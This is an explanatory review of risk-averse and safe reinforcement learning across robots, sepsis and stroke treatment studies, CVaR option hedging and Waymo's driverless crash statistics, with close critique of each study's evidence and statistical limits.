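Stachowicz and Levine conclude that fewer failures during training lead to better final policies. Their simulated car is a better test of this claim, with five training runs of 250,000 steps per method. Crashes here are rollovers, and speeds are in metres per second.

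| | Flat ground: crashes | Flat ground: final speed | Bumpy ground: crashes | Bumpy ground: final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| Without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| Without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |

Reducing crashes does not in itself seem to produce a faster policy. RACER was faster than SAC and crashed far less, which fits the claim that fewer crashes lead to a faster policy. But without its rising speed limit, RACER crashed over 50% more often and ended up just as fast. On bumpy ground, removing its uncertainty estimate raised crashes by 65% and left the final speed unchanged. Adding a safety critic to SAC on the same ground cut crashes by 27% but made the car slightly slower.

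The CVaR objective probably helps. A simulated car trained on the worst 10% of outcomes became faster and crashed less than one trained on the mean. Too much caution removed the benefit, and the car's final speed fell sharply when it trained on the worst 5% or less. Markowitz and colleagues had found a similar benefit from moderate pessimism in simulated navigation.

### A robot arm with a safety critic

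Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. An unsafe event occurs when the arm pushes too hard or enters a forbidden area. The arm's task policy still maximizes average reward, and a filter makes it more cautious:

1. Ten times a second, the task policy proposes an action.
2. A safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation and how uncertain that estimate is.
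3. If the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty at least 0.45, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.
4. The task policy regains control when its proposals pass both tests.

The critic is a network that outputs a distribution over possible risk levels. One of its outputs measures how much evidence supports the estimate, and the critic's uncertainty shrinks as this evidence grows. To check this, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and then 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck in the same place, and its uncertainty there fell each time. The critic takes 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of five networks. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near failures.

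Shithil and Liu ran three separate three-hour training sessions on the real arm for each method, then tested the final policy from each session on 50 attempts.

| | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL (standard robot learning system) | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery filter with an ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
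| SEVI, risk test only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty tests | 15 | 83% |

These results are much stronger evidence than the rally car's crash counts, because the differences are large compared with the variation between sessions (a standard deviation of 3 to 7 events). Nearly all of SEVI's advantage over the ordinary filter comes from the uncertainty test. The arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than the ordinary filter on the real arm, but only 30% and 13% fewer in two simulated tasks.

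The counts leave out failures that Shithil and Liu recorded before training began. They used 50 failed attempts to choose the two thresholds, and the critic's training data contained others. For a single session, those 50 failures plus the 15 that occurred with the filter exceed the 56 unsafe events without it. The filter becomes worthwhile over several sessions, or if an operator can stage the earlier failures gently.

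The critic is less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. When Shithil and Liu added new objects and rearranged the cables, it detected 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% under normal conditions.

The researchers scored the final policies only on success, so the trial measured safety during learning but not after deployment. Even if none of SEVI's 150 final attempts had been unsafe, the true rate of unsafe attempts could still be 2%. The task policy's reward also contains no penalty for violations, so the arm may still need the filter after training.

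### A filter with a guarantee

Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that their filter prevents violations. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a guarantee for a related method, SOOPER, which falls back on a conservative policy that engineers prepare in advance. The robot follows its learning policy at step t only if

$$C_{<t} + \gamma^t \hat Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

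where C_{<t} is the cost so far, d is the budget and Q̂ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then switching to the conservative policy. With a budget of 25, no discounting and a cost of 10 so far, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 12. If the estimate is 16, it switches immediately.

Under Wendl and colleagues' assumptions, this rule keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode with high probability. Individual episodes can still have very high costs. The guarantee also requires a conservative policy that is already safe and, if that policy comes from a simulator, a known limit on the simulator's errors. Wendl and colleagues also tested the method on hardware, but a successful test on one machine cannot show that the limit holds for another.

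Other recent work on safe learning has not yet been tested on physical robots. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces a simulated walking robot's falls during training by switching to a recovery controller.

### Walking robots with adjustable caution

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, in simulation with a distributional critic. Their main risk measure, the *Wang measure*, gives low returns extra weight without ignoring high ones. The worst fraction τ of returns receives a total weight of

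$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \kappa\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ sets the caution. At the most cautious setting used in training, κ = 1.5, the worst 10% of returns receives 59% of the weight. CVaR at α = 0.1 would give it all of the weight, and policies trained with CVaR did worse in their simulations. The policy receives the setting as an input, so an operator can change it while the robot is walking.

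The real robot was tested with three settings on steps of two heights. Each table cell shows how often it refused to climb, tried and failed, or succeeded.

| | 27 cm step | 41 cm step |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages, which imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. The paper's text has these numbers the other way round.)

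The robot could not climb the higher step at any setting, and the cautious robot avoided six of seven hopeless attempts. That difference is very unlikely to be chance. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot succeeded most often and failed least often. This may be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that caution makes the robot safer on steps it can climb. With so few tries, the trial could detect only very common failures. Even eight tries without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%.

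In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained policies for another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on flat simulated ground. The cautious policies maximized average return subject to a constraint on the CVaR of return. The real robot then walked on a flat floor, up a ramp and over artificial grass that hid soft cones 11 cm high.

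| | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Risk-neutral | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy was the steadiest on grass, but it could not climb the ramp in 30% of its trials there. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each policy on each surface, but most of their percentages cannot come from 15 trials, while all of them could come from 20. With either number, only the gap between 70% and 30% on the ramp is unlikely to be due to chance. Every policy succeeded in every trial on the flat floor, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18% if there were 15 trials, or 14% if there were 20.

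Since the best level of caution depends on the ground, Zeng and Dixit added a program that tries each policy and increasingly chooses the one with the highest reward. On the floor and the ramp, it settled on that policy within about two minutes. On grass, it dropped the α = 0.05 policy, which had kept the robot upright most often but had the lowest reward. They acknowledge that the program does not account for risk. A robot can therefore lose the benefit of cautious training if a later step selects its policy by average reward.

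Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an Aliengo robot for CVaR at α = 0.5 in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*. Whenever the simulated robot tilted too far or strained its joints, it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a large penalty. They intended these penalties to affect the tail while barely changing the mean. But CVaR at α = 0.5 can at most double the weight of any outcome, so penalties that barely change the mean can't change this CVaR much either. Something else probably explains most of the improvement in simulation, where the robot landed safely from a 40 cm platform 93% of the time, compared with 14% for the standard method. For the real robot, they provide photographs and videos but no trial counts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

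### The simulation gap

The simulation gap can change which policy looks best. In Zeng and Dixit's simulations, the risk-neutral policy did best on a 20-degree slope. On the real ramp, it had the lowest success rate and earned less reward per second than the policy with α = 0.25. Zeng and Dixit attribute its failures to a loss of balance after unexpected contacts, which a smooth simulated slope doesn't produce.

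In simulation, the cautiously trained policy (α = 0.05) had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of the risk-neutral one when the robot's speed readings drifted or its commands arrived late. But the risk-neutral policy was better when the strength of the joint controllers varied.

Engineers often try to close the gap between simulation and reality by varying friction, weight and other physical properties during training, a method called *domain randomization*. The robot then has to cope with many simulated conditions, some of which may resemble the real ones. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) used this method to train a scaled racing car that beat an expert human driver. Moderate variation helped the policy work on the real car, but too much made the policy perform worse.

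Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, added the risk setting to a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a depth camera. In 800 attempts at a difficult picking task, cautious settings improved the average of the worst 20% of returns. They could not train a CVaR policy for this task, and in a navigation task their CVaR policies performed much worse at levels below 0.05. Their method also assumes that the critic's predicted distribution is correct, which is least likely in conditions that the simulator didn't include. They say the next step is to test the method on the physical robot.

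## Studies of recorded medical and financial decisions

Hospitals keep records of how doctors treated thousands of patients and what happened to them. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on such records alone, without trial and error, which could kill patients in medicine or lose capital in finance. Agents do sometimes learn by interacting with people. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, cite recent clinical trials of agents that decide, for example, whether to send a health message to someone's phone. A mistake there does little harm, although annoyed users may delete the app.

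Doctors and traders also need evidence that a policy trained offline works before they will use it. That evidence usually comes from records too, and it is scarcest for the worst outcomes.

### Importance weights

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under another one. The most direct method is importance sampling, here used to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. A patient with T decisions gets the weight

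$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of w times the return. Suppose doctors give a drug to half of the patients in some condition, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Treated patients then get a weight of 2 and untreated patients a weight of 0, so each treated patient stands in for one whom the doctors left untreated.

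This works only if doctors sometimes did what the new policy recommends. The records must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

The larger difficulty is that weights multiply across decisions. If doctors agree with the new policy half the time, independently at each decision, the chance that they agree 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. A set of 20,000 patient records then has a 98% chance of containing no full match. Any patient who did match would have a weight of about a million.

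Real agreement is less random than this, but the problem remains. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a policy for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167. The 25 had shorter stays in intensive care, with an average of 3.7 decisions compared with 13 for all patients. If each decision independently had a 50% chance of matching, a patient with four decisions would have a 1 in 16 chance of a full match, but one with 13 would have a 1 in 8,192 chance. The method therefore mostly discards patients with long and complicated illnesses.

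Other estimators reduce the variation but have drawbacks. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns but introduces bias. *Doubly robust* methods add a model that predicts returns and use the weights to correct its errors. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these methods still depend on the effective number of patients. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a model to predict the new policy's return from each state. It uses every record, but its predictions are guesses where doctors never tried a treatment.

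The bias can lead to absurd conclusions. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' weighted estimates, the best policy was never to treat anyone. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither fluids nor blood pressure drugs, and they were less ill to begin with.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy for these decisions on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.

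Weighted importance sampling gave an estimated value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, half the 16.4% who died in hospital. No drug trial in sepsis gives reason to expect so large a gain from adjusting fluids and vasopressors, so the estimate should have raised suspicion.

As further evidence, the study reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom worked on the AI Clinician, had found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones doctors give, so almost any policy looks best among patients who received small doses.

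Small technical choices also change the recommendations. The AI Clinician sorts patients into groups with similar measurements and learns one treatment per group. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated this kind of grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26% of treatments.

Russell Jeter and co-authors examined recommendations for individual patients and objected to those that called for vasopressors in people with normal blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to the discussion with further details of the method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

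Offline agents can learn dangerous policies for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so an offline agent may learn that doing almost nothing, which doctors rarely try, is better. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies learn this. The usual remedy is to forbid actions that the records don't support. For instance, the policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) can't recommend a vasopressor in a state where no doctor used one. This prevents some reckless advice, but it also prevents the policy from recommending treatments that doctors have overlooked.

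### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and doctors disagree about when to add vasopressin. Each hour, the agent decides only whether to start it. The study trained the agent on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested the rule on 628 other patients there and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

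In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctors' actions matched the rule, but this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

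| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result, outside hospitals | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, with hospital characteristics added | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant |

An unrecorded factor could explain the entire main result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. The records lack the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, either of which could plausibly be such a factor. Two checks designed to expose false associations found none, which is somewhat reassuring.

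The benefit is also larger than in randomized trials. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors reading such studies, pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. These trials mostly tested whether to use the drug, so timing could still matter. In the largest trial described in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin did not improve survival among all 778 patients. Among the less severely ill, 35.8% died within 90 days with vasopressin and 46.1% without it. That supports starting earlier, but later trials often fail to confirm differences found in subgroups.

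OVISS is a better study than the AI Clinician because it addresses a simpler question and reports the analyses that weaken its conclusion. Its results are a good reason to run a trial, but they don't justify giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients.

### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an offline result can pass the usual checks and still be wrong. Rhee trained policies on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six combinations of clot-preventing and cholesterol-lowering drugs. Importance weighting reduced the effective sample to about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

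With one reward design, the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). By Rhee's approximate calculation, an unrecorded factor would have needed a strength of about 18 to account for this difference, far above the 1.46 in OVISS. When Rhee adjusted the reward for how each patient was likely to fare given their condition at admission, the improvement shrank to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

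This should not happen if the evaluation is accurate. A prediction made at admission is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it can't change the difference between two policies. The original gain probably came from a modeling error that attributed the better outcomes of healthier patients to their treatment. The adjusted reward also drops an extra penalty for death, which could account for part of the change. The comparison using one-year outcomes is cleaner because neither version of its final reward includes that penalty. In that comparison, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

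Rhee's data are poorly suited to reinforcement learning because patients have only two decision points and almost none of their recorded features change between them. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even allowing for both problems, the original claim is weak, because the claimed gain of 0.0101 is only about 6% of the smallest difference that stroke doctors consider important.

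### Prospective trials

A randomized trial avoids these problems because chance, not the doctor's judgment, determines who gets which treatment. One such trial, VASSPR, addresses the question OVISS raised. Hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and at 0.4, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* gives a completion date of July 31, 2026, and a reporting deadline one year later.

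VASSPR will test two fixed thresholds. If the lower one saves lives, that will support the earlier start recommended in OVISS, but doctors still won't know whether a learned rule works better than simply starting early. The same limitation applies to the AI Clinician, which generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Peake and Macdonald (2026) led a 1,000-patient trial that compared two strategies of this kind, but it did not test the doses the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients.

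### The worst-off patients

The AI Clinician and OVISS studies both judged their policies by average reward and overall mortality. Replacing the average with CVaR at α = 0.1 would not help distinguish between policies. If the only outcomes are survival, scored 100, and death, scored −100, and at least 10% of patients die under each policy, the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths. CVaR is then −100 for every policy, even if one saves more lives than another. In the external datasets in OVISS, between 28% and 43% of patients died in hospital, so CVaR at this level would be the same for all realistic policies.

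Researchers can instead ask how a policy performs for patients who are especially hard to treat. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system, which isn't strictly a reinforcement learning agent, finds similar past patients, estimates mortality for 12 treatments and recommends the one with the lowest estimate. Its estimated value was 2.97 points above the doctors' on 6,928 patients, but 2.98 points below among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. That shortfall against the doctors could be due to chance, but the drop from other patients to these is unlikely to be. Severity alone did not explain the drop, since the system did about as well for patients with high organ failure scores as for the rest.

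An average gain can therefore hide poor advice in the cases where doctors most want help. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how doctors use such advice by giving 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, with treatments rated in advance by five experts. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation, a difference that may be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. The physicians who saw it clearly did better than that, often by choosing a treatment close to a poor recommendation instead of the recommendation itself. Evaluating a policy as if doctors always followed it can thus overstate its harm as well as its benefit.

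Other researchers look for *dead ends*, states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. In 2021, Mehdi Fatemi, Taylor Killian and co-authors proposed a rule for avoiding them. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The agent learns these probabilities from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. This is a more modest use of records than finding the best treatment, because the agent only has to learn which treatments to avoid.

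Killian, Sonali Parbhoo and Marzyeh Ghassemi later added a distributional critic and CVaR, and their method flagged patients at risk about ten hours earlier on average. Part of that lead is automatic, because a more pessimistic estimate crosses a fixed alarm threshold sooner. Records also can't prove that a state is a dead end. If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient in some condition and all of them die, the condition looks hopeless even if an untried treatment would have worked.

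### Estimating a tail from someone else's decisions

Risk-averse offline learning has little data to learn from, because only a small part of the records resembles what the new policy would do, and only a small part of that lies in the tail. The worst 10% of Gottesman and colleagues' 25 matching patients would be two or three people, and the worst 1% of Rhee's effective sample of 94 is a single patient. An outcome that doctors have always prevented, such as a fatal reaction to a dose they never give, doesn't appear in the records.

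In 2021, Núria Armengol Urpí, Sebastian Curi and Andreas Krause addressed both sources of risk, missing data and bad luck, with a method called O-RAAC. One network learns to imitate the recorded actions, and a second can make small adjustments to its proposals. Staying close to the recorded actions limits the danger from missing data. To address bad luck within the data, the second network is trained to raise a tail measure such as CVaR, which a distributional critic estimates.

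In simulated driving and robot tasks, the method learned policies with better tail outcomes than risk-neutral offline training. Urpí and co-authors could verify this by running the policies in the simulator. Hospitals have no such simulator, and the critic's prediction of tail outcomes is weak evidence because the policy was trained to maximize that prediction. The protection also depends on whose actions the agent imitates. If doctors regularly make a mistake with a certain kind of patient, a policy that stays close to their recorded decisions will repeat the mistake.

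### Medical devices that keep learning

The policies above stop changing once training ends. A system that kept learning in a hospital would gradually diverge from the one regulators had reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration handles this with a *predetermined change control plan*, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the planned changes in advance, explains how it will retrain and test the device, and assesses the risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to changes if the provider specified them and had them assessed at the start.

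Neither approach requires a tail measure. A manufacturer could promise that an update will not lower average accuracy, but a small group of patients could still do worse. Regulators can ask for results by subgroup, but data on rare groups is as scarce for each update as it was for the original approval.

### Hedging with CVaR

Evaluating a new policy on recorded data is easier in finance than in medicine. A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, whereas a price history shows roughly what any small trader would have earned, because small trades hardly move the price. Analysts can therefore test a new policy on past prices without importance weights.

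Hedging is a natural use of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. A bank that has sold an option trades in the underlying share to offset what it may owe the buyer, and training minimizes the CVaR of the final loss, including trading costs. Suppose that without a hedge the bank earns 5 in 95% of cases and loses 45 in the rest. With a hedge, those outcomes become a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. The hedge lowers the average profit from 2.5 to 0.5 but cuts the average loss in the worst 10% of cases from 20 to 4.

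Some risk-averse trading research measures risk across all returns, not only in the tail. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, describes agents judged by the *Sharpe ratio*. This is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it penalizes windfalls, as variance does.

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines a CVaR objective with a filter for individual trades. The agent hedges a portfolio linked to the S&P 500 and to an index of its expected volatility. A distributional critic estimates the tail of the losses, and α, the fraction of outcomes counted as the tail, is reduced from 0.10 to 0.025 during training. At 0.025, only one in 40 randomly sampled quantiles would fall in the tail, so the method samples more of them there.

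Before each trade, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted trade closest to the one the agent proposed. Its rules limit borrowing, the size of each adjustment and the remaining exposure. It also logs which rule forced a change, so a risk manager can see why the bank traded less than the agent proposed. The filter guarantees that the portfolio stays within the limits as long as the optimization has a solution and the market model's error stays within an assumed bound.

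In Zhang's simulations, the method reduced losses in the worst 1–3% of outcomes and left ordinary results about the same as with the filter alone. The evidence is mainly graphs, and a table of simpler versions of the method shows only whether each measure rose or fell. Zhang mentions samples of 200 and 400 price paths, and the worst 1–3% of 200 is two to six paths. The formal definition of CVaR is also confusing because it treats α as a confidence level, so at α = 0.025 it would average nearly all losses, although the training formula uses the tail.

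All of these markets are synthetic. They exclude contradictory price quotes that would allow a risk-free profit, and the tests vary volatility, correlations and trading costs. Zhang acknowledges that the markets omit news, structural breaks and much of how real exchanges work. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also used simulated prices in their extreme-value hedging experiment.

Oskari Mikkilä and Juho Kanniainen trained a hedging agent on six years of intraday S&P 500 option prices, and it did better on later data than an agent trained on synthetic prices. This is encouraging for hedging in general, but six years contain only about 1,500 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about 38 days, many of them from the same few crises. Testing on recorded prices is also least reliable in a crisis, when buyers disappear and even modest trades can move the price. Live trading would provide stronger evidence,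 but banks rarely publish their hedging losses.

### Money and health

In finance, at least, people can state what they want to avoid. Losses are measured in money and can be added across days, and bank regulators already use expected shortfall to measure risk. A bank and its supervisor can disagree about the tail level α used in that measure while accepting the same list of losses.

Medicine has no agreed ranking of outcomes. OVISS combined death, blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose into one reward, using coefficients the researchers chose. When they weighted every part equally, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. One stroke patient may prefer a small risk of death to a larger risk of severe disability, while another may prefer the opposite. A hospital can't identify which patients belong in the worst 10% until someone decides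 how to rank these outcomes, and for whom.

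## Operating records of deployed systems

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of automated decisions in daily use, but this record is poor evidence about any training method because companies seldom disclose how much of a driving system they trained by reinforcement learning or whether they used a risk measure. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have published work that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers, but the company doesn't say how much of this its cars use. The record is more useful for learning what it takes to show that a deployed agent is safe and which failures testing misses.

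### Injuries and airbags

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
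|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact.)

The human rate comes from police reports and mileage on surface streets. Waymo weights it toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the rate in the injury row, but not in the other two, to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police.

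A company that chooses its own baseline could make its cars look safer than they are. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read reports of 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from 2021 to 2024, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60–75%). For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower (68–89%).

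The two studies find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes from very different inputs.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Human drivers, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.71 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 1.27 |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is five times that of Teoh and colleagues, who averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. But they also left out minor complaints of pain after Waymo's crashes, so each study is either inclusive or strict for both Waymo and human drivers. Even the least favorable combination, Waymo's count of its own crashes against the lower human rate, gives a reduction of 55%. A different baseline therefore seems unlikely to reverse the result for injuries on these streets.

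There is less evidence for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

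At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical test, so any number of its three crashes with serious injury or death could have been fatal. If none were, the fleet's fatal crash rate would very probably be less than half the human rate. If all three were, the 95% interval would run from about a tenth of the human rate to one and a half times it. The fleet has driven almost the distance that RAND calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but the conclusion still depends on how many of those three crashes were fatal.

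The large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but its size can't be inferred from the injury data. Fatal crashes tend to happen at high speed, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the independent study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about common causes such as speeding, but reconstructed human crashes don't include mistakes that only software makes.

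The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software, and the latest version has driven far fewer. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too little data on each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on public safety.

Other companies' records can't support even the injury comparison, since no national rule requires them to report their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This can show that one type makes up an unusually large share of an operator's crashes, but not whether its cars crash more often overall, because doubling the rate of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

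### Objections to the human baseline

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe", because a careful driver also beats it. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the safety benefit is unproven and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Calling the benefit unproven is too strong for injuries but fair for deaths.

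Newer cars crash less, but the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Empty cars lower the injury rate regardless of driving skill, because they have no occupants to hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. About 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with occupied cars. The lack of occupants cannot explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all severities, or the airbag figures, since airbags deploy in empty cars too.

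### Harms outside the crash count

*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking has injured test drivers who supervise Waymo and Zoox cars from inside, some badly enough to miss months of work. Waymo's comparison leaves out these injuries because it covers only miles without a human driver, and because hard braking without contact isn't a crash. Hard braking can prevent a collision, but if designers penalize collisions and not the force of the braking, they should expect an agent to accept many braking injuries to avoid one minor collision.

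The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a van, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it can miss harm a car causes by stopping in an awkward place.

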